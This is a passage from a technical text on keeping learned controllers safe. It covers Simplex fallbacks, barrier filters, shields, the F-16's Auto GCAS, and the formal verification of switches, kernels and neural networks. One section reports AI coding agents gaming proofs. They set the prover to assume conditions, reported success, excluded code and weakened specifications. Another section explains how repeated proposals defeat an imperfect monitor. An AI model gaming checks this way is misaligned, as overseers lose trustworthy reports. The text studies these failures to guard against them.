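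A real design would add a few metres so that the cars don't end up touching. That would still be far below the 52 m that the benchmark's gap rule requires at this speed. The network could break that rule for hours without triggering the switch, because this recoverable set protects only against collisions. To enforce the gap rule too, the engineer would have to treat every state that breaks it as unsafe and calculate a new, smaller recoverable set.

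### Correcting the command

Switching leaves the network alone until the last moment and then ignores it completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function b of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible while limiting how fast the system approaches the edge. In its usual form, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

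‖u − u_network‖² subject to ∇b(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −γ b(x)

Here x is the state, f(x) describes how it changes without a command, and G(x)u is the effect of the command. The left side of the condition is the rate at which b changes, and the constant γ sets how quickly b may shrink. As b approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so b never becomes negative.

For the cruise controller, b can be the spare room that would remain after both cars braked to a stop:

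b = gap − v²/12 + w²/16

where v is the follower's speed and w the leader's. If the leader is braking at its full 8 m/s², its remaining stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as it moves forward, and its speed cancels out. For a follower with acceleration a, b then changes at the rate −v(1 + a/6), so the filter's condition becomes

a ≤ 6 × (γb/v − 1)

The table compares the filter, with γ = 2 per second, to a switch with a 0.2 s delay. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s.

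| Gap | Spare room b | Command after switching | Highest command the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 m | 20 m | Whatever the network asks, up to 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 34 m | 15 m | Whatever the network asks, up to 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 26 m | 7.5 m | −6 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 19 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, which is more comfortable for passengers and safer for the car behind. A larger γ makes the correction later and more abrupt. This simple version assumes the brakes respond instantly, so, like the switch, it needs several more metres to allow for the delay.

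A filter is harder to build for more complicated systems. Two cars on a straight road have an obvious b, but Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that finding a suitable function is computationally hard in general. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, so *Physical AI* still requires a fallback for cases where the optimisation fails.

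### Removing unsafe actions from a menu

A shield suits controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions. It removes the unsafe actions, and the network picks from the rest. Suppose the cruise network can command 2, 0, −3 or −6 m/s² and has 2 m of spare room. In the next 0.1 s, the first two commands could use up 4 m and 3 m, so the shield removes them. The third could use up only 1.5 m, so it stays. Phan and colleagues point out that methods for deriving shields from a formal specification usually need a finite number of states and actions, so engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as distance into steps.

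A network that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield removes. Phan and colleagues showed this with networks trained to balance a pendulum. They first replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained on the replacement. When they tested these networks without the shield, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable command, after about 15 steps on average. In a second version, they kept each unrecoverable command as a training example with a large penalty and used the fallback only to end the run safely. These networks produced no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 test runs. A developer should therefore record the network's original command as well as the command the shield allowed.

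### Two early designs for neural controllers

In the original Simplex architecture, the unverified controller stayed off after a switch until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control automatically and retrained the network while the fallback was in charge. They tested this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles, where the fallback had to take over at least once in 456 of 10,000 runs. The retraining used about 71,000 updates. In 1,000 test runs without the fallback's protection, the number in which the network issued an unrecoverable command fell from 100 before retraining to 8 after, and the number in which the rover reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in every run, so part of the improvement may come from learning that particular field.

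The fallback itself can be difficult to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it by checking the fallback's plans instead of its program. In each cycle, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the network's next command and ends in a condition that stays safe indefinitely. The monitor simulates the sequence and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

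For the cruise controller, a plan might be to follow the network for 0.1 s and then brake to a stop. The proof again works step by step. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, however badly either controller behaves.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. Their fallback used neural networks developed to avoid collisions between two aircraft. It failed with three aircraft, two of which came within 175 ft of each other (a near collision is anything under 500 ft). With the monitor enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 ft, the closest approach was 1,602 ft. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming no closer than 1,500.5 ft.

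The small margin in the last case shows how little the monitor interfered, but that margin depended on a simulator that predicted the aircraft's motion exactly. With real aircraft, the monitor would have to simulate a range of possible motions. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about 2 ms per check. The same calculation is much harder for an F-16 model because it has 16 state variables and complicated equations.

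### Proving only the recovery

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that proofs about a high-performance controller are weakest where they matter most, because models of skidding tyres or sharp manoeuvres are poor. They instead surround a cautious reference path with a tube of states and prove that a recovery controller brings the system back towards the path from anywhere inside the tube, even with limited disturbances. The high-performance controller may do anything while the system stays in the tube.

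They compared this method with two filters in a simulated drone flight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The results for 20 flights were:

| Method | Flights without a collision | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 0 | – |
| Barrier filter that uses the recovery controller | 20 | 6.7 s |
| Switching to the recovery controller | 20 | 5.2 s |

The standard filter failed because it protected a ball of radius 0.30 m, while the real obstacle extended at least 0.66 m from its centre in every direction. The other two methods allowed for the largest possible obstacle. The comparison therefore shows how much a filter depends on having the right safe set, not that barrier filters are generally unsafe. Comparing the other two methods is more informative because they used the same pair of controllers. Switching was 22.5 per cent faster because the drone followed its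 fast plan exactly until the switch, whereas the other filter kept pushing it away from the obstacle.

Berrueta and colleagues also ran their method on a full-size racing car in the rain at up to 20 m/s. In 30 minutes, the car switched from its aggressive line to the cautious one eight times and recovered each time. This is good evidence that the calculations run fast enough on a real vehicle, but eight successful recoveries are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent.

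### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The longest service record for this kind of fallback comes from an aircraft flown by a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

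Auto GCAS combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain map. It checks the aircraft's projected path and starts the recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It waits that long so that pilots flying low on purpose can trust it not to interfere. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

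The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air and Space Forces Magazine reported two saved pilots within four months. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher figure may be newer. The laboratory also states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

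The saves are strong evidence that an automatic fallback can rescue an aircraft from a controller that has stopped working properly. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. Air and Space Forces Magazine reported that earlier tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Even if every one had succeeded, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one in 530 fails.

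Auto GCAS's task is also unusually easy for a fallback. The ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. A car's fallback has to deal with other drivers, whom it can locate only through sensors.

The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that also avoids other aircraft. This is closer to a car's problem than avoiding the ground is, because the obstacles move.

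### How retries defeat an imperfect check

Unlike an F-16 pilot, who gives the aircraft one command at a time, a learned planner may keep proposing manoeuvres until the monitor accepts one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that these repeated attempts can make a good check almost worthless.

Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad proposals, and all the planner's proposals are bad. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is

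1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that the monitor accepts at least one bad proposal is 0.40 after 10 proposals and 0.92 after 50. The planner can reach these odds just by proposing different manoeuvres, without trying to deceive the monitor. If the monitor's errors were identical for every proposal, retrying would leave the chance at 5 per cent. In the worst case, where each proposal fools the monitor on a different occasion, 20 tries would be enough to get a bad one through every time.

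Wan and colleagues address this by approving a set of actions before looking at any proposal. For the cruise controller, the monitor would calculate the highest acceleration that is safe across the full range of gaps and speeds consistent with its sensor readings. The network may then propose any number of commands, but only those within that limit reach the car. Every approved command is safe as long as the true gap and speeds are within the estimated range. If they fall outside it, the limit may be too high, but the number of proposals doesn't affect how often that happens.

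They prove that this condition is exact. Whatever controller proposes the actions, the highest possible chance of carrying out a bad one equals the chance that the approved set contains a bad one. The chance of a safety violation over a whole run is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range, each ε is the chance of an error in calculating the approved set at one step, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback and its design. If the calculation is fixed and always respects the estimated range, every ε is zero.

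Γ has to cover the whole run, because small risks add up quickly at ten decisions a second. If each decision carried a separate risk of one in a billion, the bound would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 500 times the 7 × 10⁻⁸ left in the fault tree for wrong commands from the network.

### Replacing the controller

The bound does not depend on the learned controller, so it still holds after a developer retrains or replaces its network. A worse network only makes the fallback take over more often.

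Wan and colleagues require that the network have no other route to the actuator. A diagnostic connection that can also send throttle commands violates this requirement, and so does a rule that skips the check when the network's reported confidence is high.

The fallback's risk η must also hold for the worst possible network. Suppose the brakes fail to respond properly in one emergency stop out of 100,000. If the network triggers the fallback once in 1,000 hours, this adds 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If a new version triggers it ten times an hour, it adds 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. A developer who wants to swap networks freely therefore has to either show that the fallback is reliable enough for constant use or limit how often it may act before the car has to stop driving itself.

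### When two situations look the same

Certifying the whole set does not help if the sensors give the same readings in a safe situation and a dangerous one. For example, heavy spray might hide a stopped lorry, so that the readings are identical to those from an empty road. Holding 30 m/s would then be fatal, although it is safe when the road is empty. Any monitor that allows this speed on the empty road 95 per cent of the time must allow it just as often when the lorry is there.

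Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

α bounds the chance that the monitor approves an unsafe set in the dangerous situation, and β the chance that it refuses the useful action in the safe one. δ measures how well the sensor readings separate the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. To refuse at most 5 per cent of useful commands and approve at most one in 1,000 dangerous ones, the monitor needs a δ of at least 0.949. More readings raise δ only if they differ between the two situations, so an hour of identical radar echoes is no better than one echo.

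The limit applies to every monitor, including a learned one, but safe operation is still possible. Designers can prevent the dangerous situation, for example by running the car only on a track closed to other traffic. The car can also take only actions that are safe in both situations, which in spray means slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can see. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over. A different kind of sensor may also tell the situations apart.

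### Errors in what the monitor measures

Most perception errors are less serious than failing to detect a lorry, and engineers can allow for them with a larger gap. If the radar can overestimate the gap by 2 m and the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the cruise controller's minimum gap rises from 26.8 to about 32.5 m. A reading that is 0.1 s old has the same effect as another 0.1 s of switching delay and adds a further 4 m. *Physical AI* warns that too much perception delay can invalidate the guarantee.

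Such margins require a trustworthy limit on the error, which is hard to establish when a neural network estimates distances from camera images. The limits for all the measurements must also hold at the same time. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 measurements, each within its range 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 13 are within range only 51 per cent of the time.

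Smoothing noisy measurements can disable a barrier filter. In tests in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter removed the current command from the safety condition, so the filter had no influence on the plant and every run failed. Adding a safety margin instead kept every run safe, but the command still jittered with the noise. Building the smoothing into the filter's own calculation kept every run safe in one version and 92 per cent of runs safe in a version that responded more slowly.

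*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by having a learned perception network and a safety component work together. This can help with objects the network overlooks, but only if the safety component can detect them from its own measurements.

### A wrong model of the plant

The 26.8 m gap assumes that the follower can brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres reduce this to 5 m/s² while the leader can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 42 m. A monitor that still uses 26.8 m would let the follower get too close. In the worst case, the follower would hit the stopped leader at about 12 m/s (45 km/h), even though the monitor and fallback had both worked as programmed.

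An engineer can design for the worst brakes and roads the car might have, but this makes the gap very large in ordinary conditions. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a set of possible models, which for a car might describe dry, wet and icy roads. The filter uses recent prediction errors to select the models for which its commands must be safe. A tolerance setting determines how many it selects, from only the best match to the whole set.

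This works well if the differences show up in ordinary driving. But a car cruising at a steady speed behaves almost the same on dry and wet roads, so its recent motion is weak evidence of how well it will brake. The tolerance should therefore be wide enough to keep the wet-road model until a braking test or another sensor rules it out.

### Having no good fallback

A fallback that can do little has a small recoverable set, so the network must stay far from danger or be overridden often. Phan and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by delivering insulin. The fallback could only turn off the insulin pump and couldn't remove insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore had to predict the effect of each dose over time and intervene well before the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

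Having several fallbacks can enlarge the set of recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a mobile robot several verified controllers and works out at run time which states each can recover from in the current conditions. The robot stayed safe during fault injection and while a controller trained by imitation was driving. Adhikary and Dey instead design each fallback to recover from as many states as possible within a deadline. Their method applies to systems that behave almost linearly around a normal operating point, so it would suit a boiler better than a skidding car.

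Sometimes no safe command exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports tests of a barrier filter on a real robot among pedestrians. The robot's cameras could detect a person too late for any command to satisfy the safety condition, so the designers let the filter violate the condition at a penalty and always return a command. This is sensible because the robot has to do something, but the filter does not guarantee safety in those moments. An engineer should count these moments and treat each one as a failure of the assumptions.

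### Switching back and forth

If the cruise controller returned control to the network as soon as the gap exceeded 26.8 m again, the network might accelerate and trigger the fallback a moment later. The car would jerk between full braking and acceleration. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, because each switch can add a disturbance before the previous one has died away.

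The usual remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the network than for switching to the fallback. At full speed, the rover in Phan and colleagues' study switched to its fallback when an obstacle was closer than 0.41 m and returned control to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. For the artificial pancreas, they simulated the network for several steps and returned control only if it would not trigger the fallback again in that time. They found the results were not very sensitive to the exact settings.

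Returning control to the learned controller needs its own safety check. The proof by Berrueta and colleagues covers only the switch to the recovery controller, and they list a certified switch back as future work.

### Safe but unable to finish

A monitor that assumes the worst about brakes, sensors and other drivers can make a system safe but nearly useless. If the cruise controller keeps a 42 m gap in dense traffic, other drivers will move into it. Each cut-in shortens the gap and triggers the fallback, which brakes hard and endangers the car behind. Faster switching and better measurements reduce the required gap without reducing safety, so improving them is often more worthwhile than making the network more skilful.

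*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving monitors check for collisions and departures from the road, but not for commands that make it impossible to finish the journey. Its monitor also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Without such checks, a delivery robot might avoid every obstacle but take so many detours that its battery runs out on a pedestrian crossing. Its designers can prevent this by counting a state as recoverable only if the robot has enough charge to reach a parking place.

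## Proving the conventional parts correct

A Simplex system protects a car from its neural network's errors only if the monitor, switch and fallback controller work. A design fault in the switch, for example, could leave the network in command after an alarm. Butler and Finelli's calculations show that testing alone cannot establish that such faults are rare enough. For small conventional programs, a proof can provide the missing confidence.

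### Requirements that fit on a page

Engineers can write down what each conventional part must do. For the cruise controller, the main requirements might be:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Voter | The output is the middle one of the three commands |
| Switch | Exactly one controller is in command, and the fallback takes command within 30 ms of an alarm |
| Watchdog firmware | The relay opens if no valid kick arrives for 120 ms, and stays open until the computer passes a self-test |
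| Operating system | No program can change another program's memory |
| Fallback controller | Once in command, it requests braking at 6 m/s² until the car stops |

Proof effort should go to these parts first, because they are short and stay the same when the developer retrains the network.

The fallback needs a second proof that braking at 6 m/s² keeps the car in the recoverable set, which requires a model of the car. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP report on nonlinear systems, three of six tools proved that a car with a conventional controller avoids collisions in one traffic scenario, taking between 32 and 573 seconds. However, the model assumed that the car's position estimate is accurate to within 2 mm, which is far more accurate than a car's radar.

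### Model checking a switch by hand

A model checker takes a list of a system's states, the possible steps between them and a property to check. It explores every state the system can reach, then either confirms that the property always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property.

Suppose the switch has two relays. One connects the network to the throttle and brakes, and the other connects the fallback to them. To save a wire, the designer sends the same pulse to both relays, and each relay changes position whenever it receives one. At the start, only the network's relay is closed. The designer wants to check that exactly one relay is closed at any time. Electrical noise can make either relay miss a pulse.

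| In command now | Both relays get the pulse | Only the network's relay gets it | Only the fallback's relay gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Fallback | Neither | Both |
| Fallback | Network | Both | Neither |
| Both | Neither | Fallback | Network |
| Neither | Both | Network | Fallback |

If no pulse goes missing, only the first column of results applies. The system goes from "network" to "fallback" and back, the search finds no new states, and the property holds, as it would on a test bench with good wiring.

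Once the model includes missed pulses, the system can go from "network" to "neither" or "both" in a single step. In the shortest counterexample, the monitor raises an alarm and the network's relay opens, but the fallback's relay misses the pulse, so nothing controls the brakes. If another pulse then reaches both relays, the network and the fallback both control the brakes.

The designer could replace the relays with a single contact that always touches either the network's wire or the fallback's. This guarantees that exactly one controller is connected, but a missed pulse would leave the network in command after an alarm. The guarantee would hold even if the contact were welded to the network's side, so the switch must also meet the 30 ms requirement.

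Model checking becomes difficult when there are too many states. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number, so 40 of them give about a trillion. Model checkers can process many similar states together. Engineers can also simplify the model, but the result then applies to the simplified model, and someone has to show that the real program matches it.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation works on the program itself. The analyser calculates a range for each variable that includes every value the variable could have, rather than following individual values. It returns either a proof that certain errors, such as overflows and divisions by zero, can't occur, or a list of places where they might.

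Suppose the monitor calculates the follower's stopping distance, v²/12, and stores it in centimetres as a 16-bit integer (maximum 32,767). If the speed is between 0 and 60 m/s, the distance is at most 30,000 cm, and the analyser reports that overflow is impossible. If the speed sensor can report up to 70 m/s, the distance can reach 40,833 cm, and the analyser raises an alarm. Ariane 5 broke up because of an overflow of this kind.

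Working with ranges makes it possible to analyse very large programs, but it also causes false alarms. The expression 1 + v − v always equals 1. An analyser that treats the two occurrences of the speed v as unrelated calculates a range of −59 to 61. Because that range includes zero, the analyser warns of a possible division by zero if the program divides by the result. More elaborate analysers track relationships between variables, which takes more computing time. Even a perfect analyser of this type would miss a wrong braking formula that causes no overflow.

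Airbus has used the method on flight software. In 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control program, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as overflow. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. Most of the effort had gone into adapting the analyser to this kind of program so that it would raise no false alarms. The proof did not cover whether the aircraft would fly correctly.

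Engineers can now choose among many automatic software verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition that ran 61 of them on 36,402 tasks in C. Each verifier takes a program and a property, such as the absence of overflow, and returns a verdict on whether the program has that property. For many properties, it must also return evidence that a separate program can check.

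### Theorem proving, Métro line 14 and seL4

In theorem proving, a small checking program verifies every step of a proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, if at least two of the three commands come from healthy units, the voter's output always lies within the range of the healthy commands. The voter outputs the middle command. If that command were higher than two healthy ones, two commands would lie below the middle, but at most one can. The same argument rules out a middle command lower than both.

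Theorem proving stalls when nobody can find a proof. Unlike a model checker's counterexample, a failed proof attempt often doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the proof is just difficult.

The driverless Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, relies on proved software for its safety functions. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote a mathematical specification and refined it step by step into a program, proving that each step preserved the requirements. The work took about 27,800 proofs, most of them automatic, and produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. Because the proofs assume working hardware, the trains also use a specially coded processor that detects its own calculation errors.

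seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put that proof at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives 25 person-years for the whole project and estimates that a repeat would take fewer than ten. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the team, the cost was under $400 per line of code, excluding one-off tools and libraries. A comparable unverified kernel had cost only two to three times less.

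A later proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets through the kernel took another 41 person-months. The team had to change how the kernel chooses which group of programs runs next, because the original method could reveal information about other groups.

In a car, seL4 could run the network and the fallback on one processor and prevent the network's program from overwriting the fallback's memory. Engineers have used its isolation proofs for the same purpose on an autonomous helicopter. But Klein and colleagues' formal models do not represent time, so showing that the fallback gets to run within 30 ms requires a separate timing analysis. The car also still needs a watchdog.

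### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers trust without proof. This includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks the machine code against the C code, so a compiler error can't invalidate the proof. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that the proofs don't cover every configuration of seL4, and that a verified kernel doesn't make the system on top of it verified.

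seL4's proofs assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. This assumption matters particularly for learned controllers because most large networks run on graphics processors, which normally use direct memory access. Adding a graphics processor to the car could break the separation between network and fallback, so engineers would also have to verify the software that controls that processor.

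A proof can cover more of the system and assume less. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The proof covers the machine code, including the start-up code, and uses a detailed model of a processor that can lose power at any moment. It therefore doesn't assume that the compiler is correct, but it does assume that the hardware model is.

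A comparison of the model's behaviour with that of an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, using 77 small test programs, revealed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk completed its requests in order, whereas the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The model was then corrected and the proof repaired.

### Bugs where the proof ends

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, measured how often such assumptions fail. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

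| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was already known to be true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which were the most complicated part and the main subject of the proofs. By contrast, one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The results are still good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover.

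They explain this as redundancy. A verified part fails only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tool contains a matching one. The connecting code had no second check, but it was only a few hundred lines long, so thorough testing was feasible. The researchers built test tools that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and fed false statements to the provers. These tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

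The researchers also tested specifications by deliberately breaking the program. In one system, they changed seven lines to disable the code that ignores repeated requests, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that code. The developers confirmed this but disagreed that it was a bug, because they understood the system's guarantees differently. They added a comment to make the limit clear. An engineer can test the car's switch the same way, by changing the model so that the contact is welded shut. If the proof still succeeds, a requirement is missing.

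Some later projects include such tests. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, make comparisons with real hardware. They also have the prover list every unproved assumption behind the final theorem.

### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list earlier automatic systems that proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in their tests. They then gave a general coding agent 4,257 theorems from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. When the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved all the theorems, 79 per cent of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Experts had already written the theorems and arranged them in a useful order, which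 is a large part of the work.

Agents have also proved new software correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), an agent proved one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. Researchers guided it but wrote none of the formal proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption component, compared with six weeks for a junior developer on a similar task. From this single comparison, he estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving. For most of the encryption methods and all the communication protocols, the proofs showed only that run-time errors such as overflows can't occur.

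The xv6 proof is the best indication of what has changed, because it covers a whole operating system kernel. Two researchers and their AI agents verified the kernel's 6,657 lines in 102 days and found 10 bugs. The work took less than one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4's original proof, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus cloud computers. The projects are not equivalent, because the seL4 team had to develop many of its own methods and the xv6 theorem does not cover secrecy between programs. But the xv6 proof does cover several processors working at once, which seL4's does not.

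Proofs have also become easier to keep up to date. Any change to xv6's source code moves instructions around and breaks proofs throughout the project. Over 25 measured updates, agents repaired the proofs in a median of 35 minutes and a maximum of 12 hours. A developer who finds a bug in a verified switch can therefore fix it without months of new proof work.

Agents still need help with proofs. In *SeVerus* (2026), a test on Rust programs, all three agents succeeded less often and cost more as the researchers removed more of the surrounding proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave their agents about 160,000 words of instructions, and found the agents poor at choosing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. Several times, an agent kept producing intermediate results for days without getting closer to the goal.

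### When the proof is right and the requirement is wrong

A proof that takes little effort is useful only if it covers the right requirements. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two items in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because no requirement specified their order. The mistake became apparent when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with an existing SSH program.

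Agents can also make a proof easier by weakening what it shows. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions, it set the prover to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, agents excluded many sections of code from the proof instead. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to simplify its proof. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files each agent shouldn't change.

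A more serious problem, which nearly went unnoticed, was that the xv6 theorem about crash recovery assumed every restart began with a fresh disk, so it did not cover data damaged in the crash. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. The checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as written.

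The best protection against a wrong specification is to keep the final theorem short enough for people to read. The xv6 project contains about 1.6 million lines, but the meaning of its main theorem depends on only about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions, plus the processor model. Errors in the intermediate specifications matter much less, because the final proof fails if those specifications don't fit together. The requirements for the car's voter and switch are far shorter, so several engineers can review every line.

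The people who write those requirements should work separately from the agent that writes the program. If one agent writes the code, the specification and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, which removes the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues described. Tests against independent equipment, like the one that exposed the SSH error, help because they don't depend on the agent's assumptions.

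Proving that the fallback controller meets its requirement doesn't rule out hazards that the requirement omits. An agent might quickly prove that the controller requests braking at 6 m/s² until the car stops. The proof would still hold if the car stopped on a level crossing, because the requirement doesn't restrict where the car may stop. Engineers have to find such cases through hazard analysis before they ask for a proof.

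## Proving properties of the neural network and its control loop

A verified monitor and fallback limit the harm a bad network can do, but each takeover interrupts normal operation, and some systems have no good fallback, so engineers also want proofs about the network itself. They can't check its weights against a design document, but the weights define an exact calculation, so a program can try to prove or disprove a precise statement about its results.

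### Questions about a single output

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of safe outputs, and tries to determine whether every input in the region gives a safe output. For the cruise network, an engineer might ask whether the command is always negative when the gap is 40 to 45 m, the follower is travelling at 30 to 31 m/s and the lead car is 3 to 5 m/s slower. The gap rule requires at least 52 m at that speed, so the follower should be slowing down. Engineers call this an open-loop question because it concerns one pass through the network and ignores how the cars then move.

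The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the region with an unsafe output), or runs out of time. Testing can find a counterexample but can't realistically rule one out, because this region contains about 4 × 10¹⁸ different inputs in the usual 32-bit number format. A computer that tried a billion a second would need over 130 years to test them all.

### Working out bounds by hand

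A network with two neurons is enough to show how verifiers avoid trying every input. Both neurons receive the same number x, and the output is the first minus the second:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The cruise network uses ReLU, which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output y stays below 0.1 when the input x is between −1 and 1. The output is always 0.

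The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range contains the true value but is too wide to be useful. It includes the case where one neuron is at 1 and the other at 0, which is impossible because x would have to be both 1 and at most 0.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is never below the curve and the line x/2 is never above it. The largest possible difference is then

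y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

By symmetry, y is at least −1/2, so the range is half as wide as before. With a lower line of 0 instead of x/2, the upper bound would be (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 and is no better than the interval bound. Good verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

A range of −1/2 to 1/2 still isn't enough, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both neurons output 0 and y = 0. If x is positive, both output x and y = x − x = 0, which completes the proof. The verifier has to keep the expression x − x in the second case, because replacing each x with its range of 0 to 1 would give −1 to 1 again.

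Branch and bound repeats these steps on larger networks. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases and calculates bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove it safe and stops if it finds a counterexample. It can split either the inputs or the neurons. Dividing each of the cruise network's five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. But a small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, so verifiers usually split the neurons of image networks.

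### Why the worst case is hard

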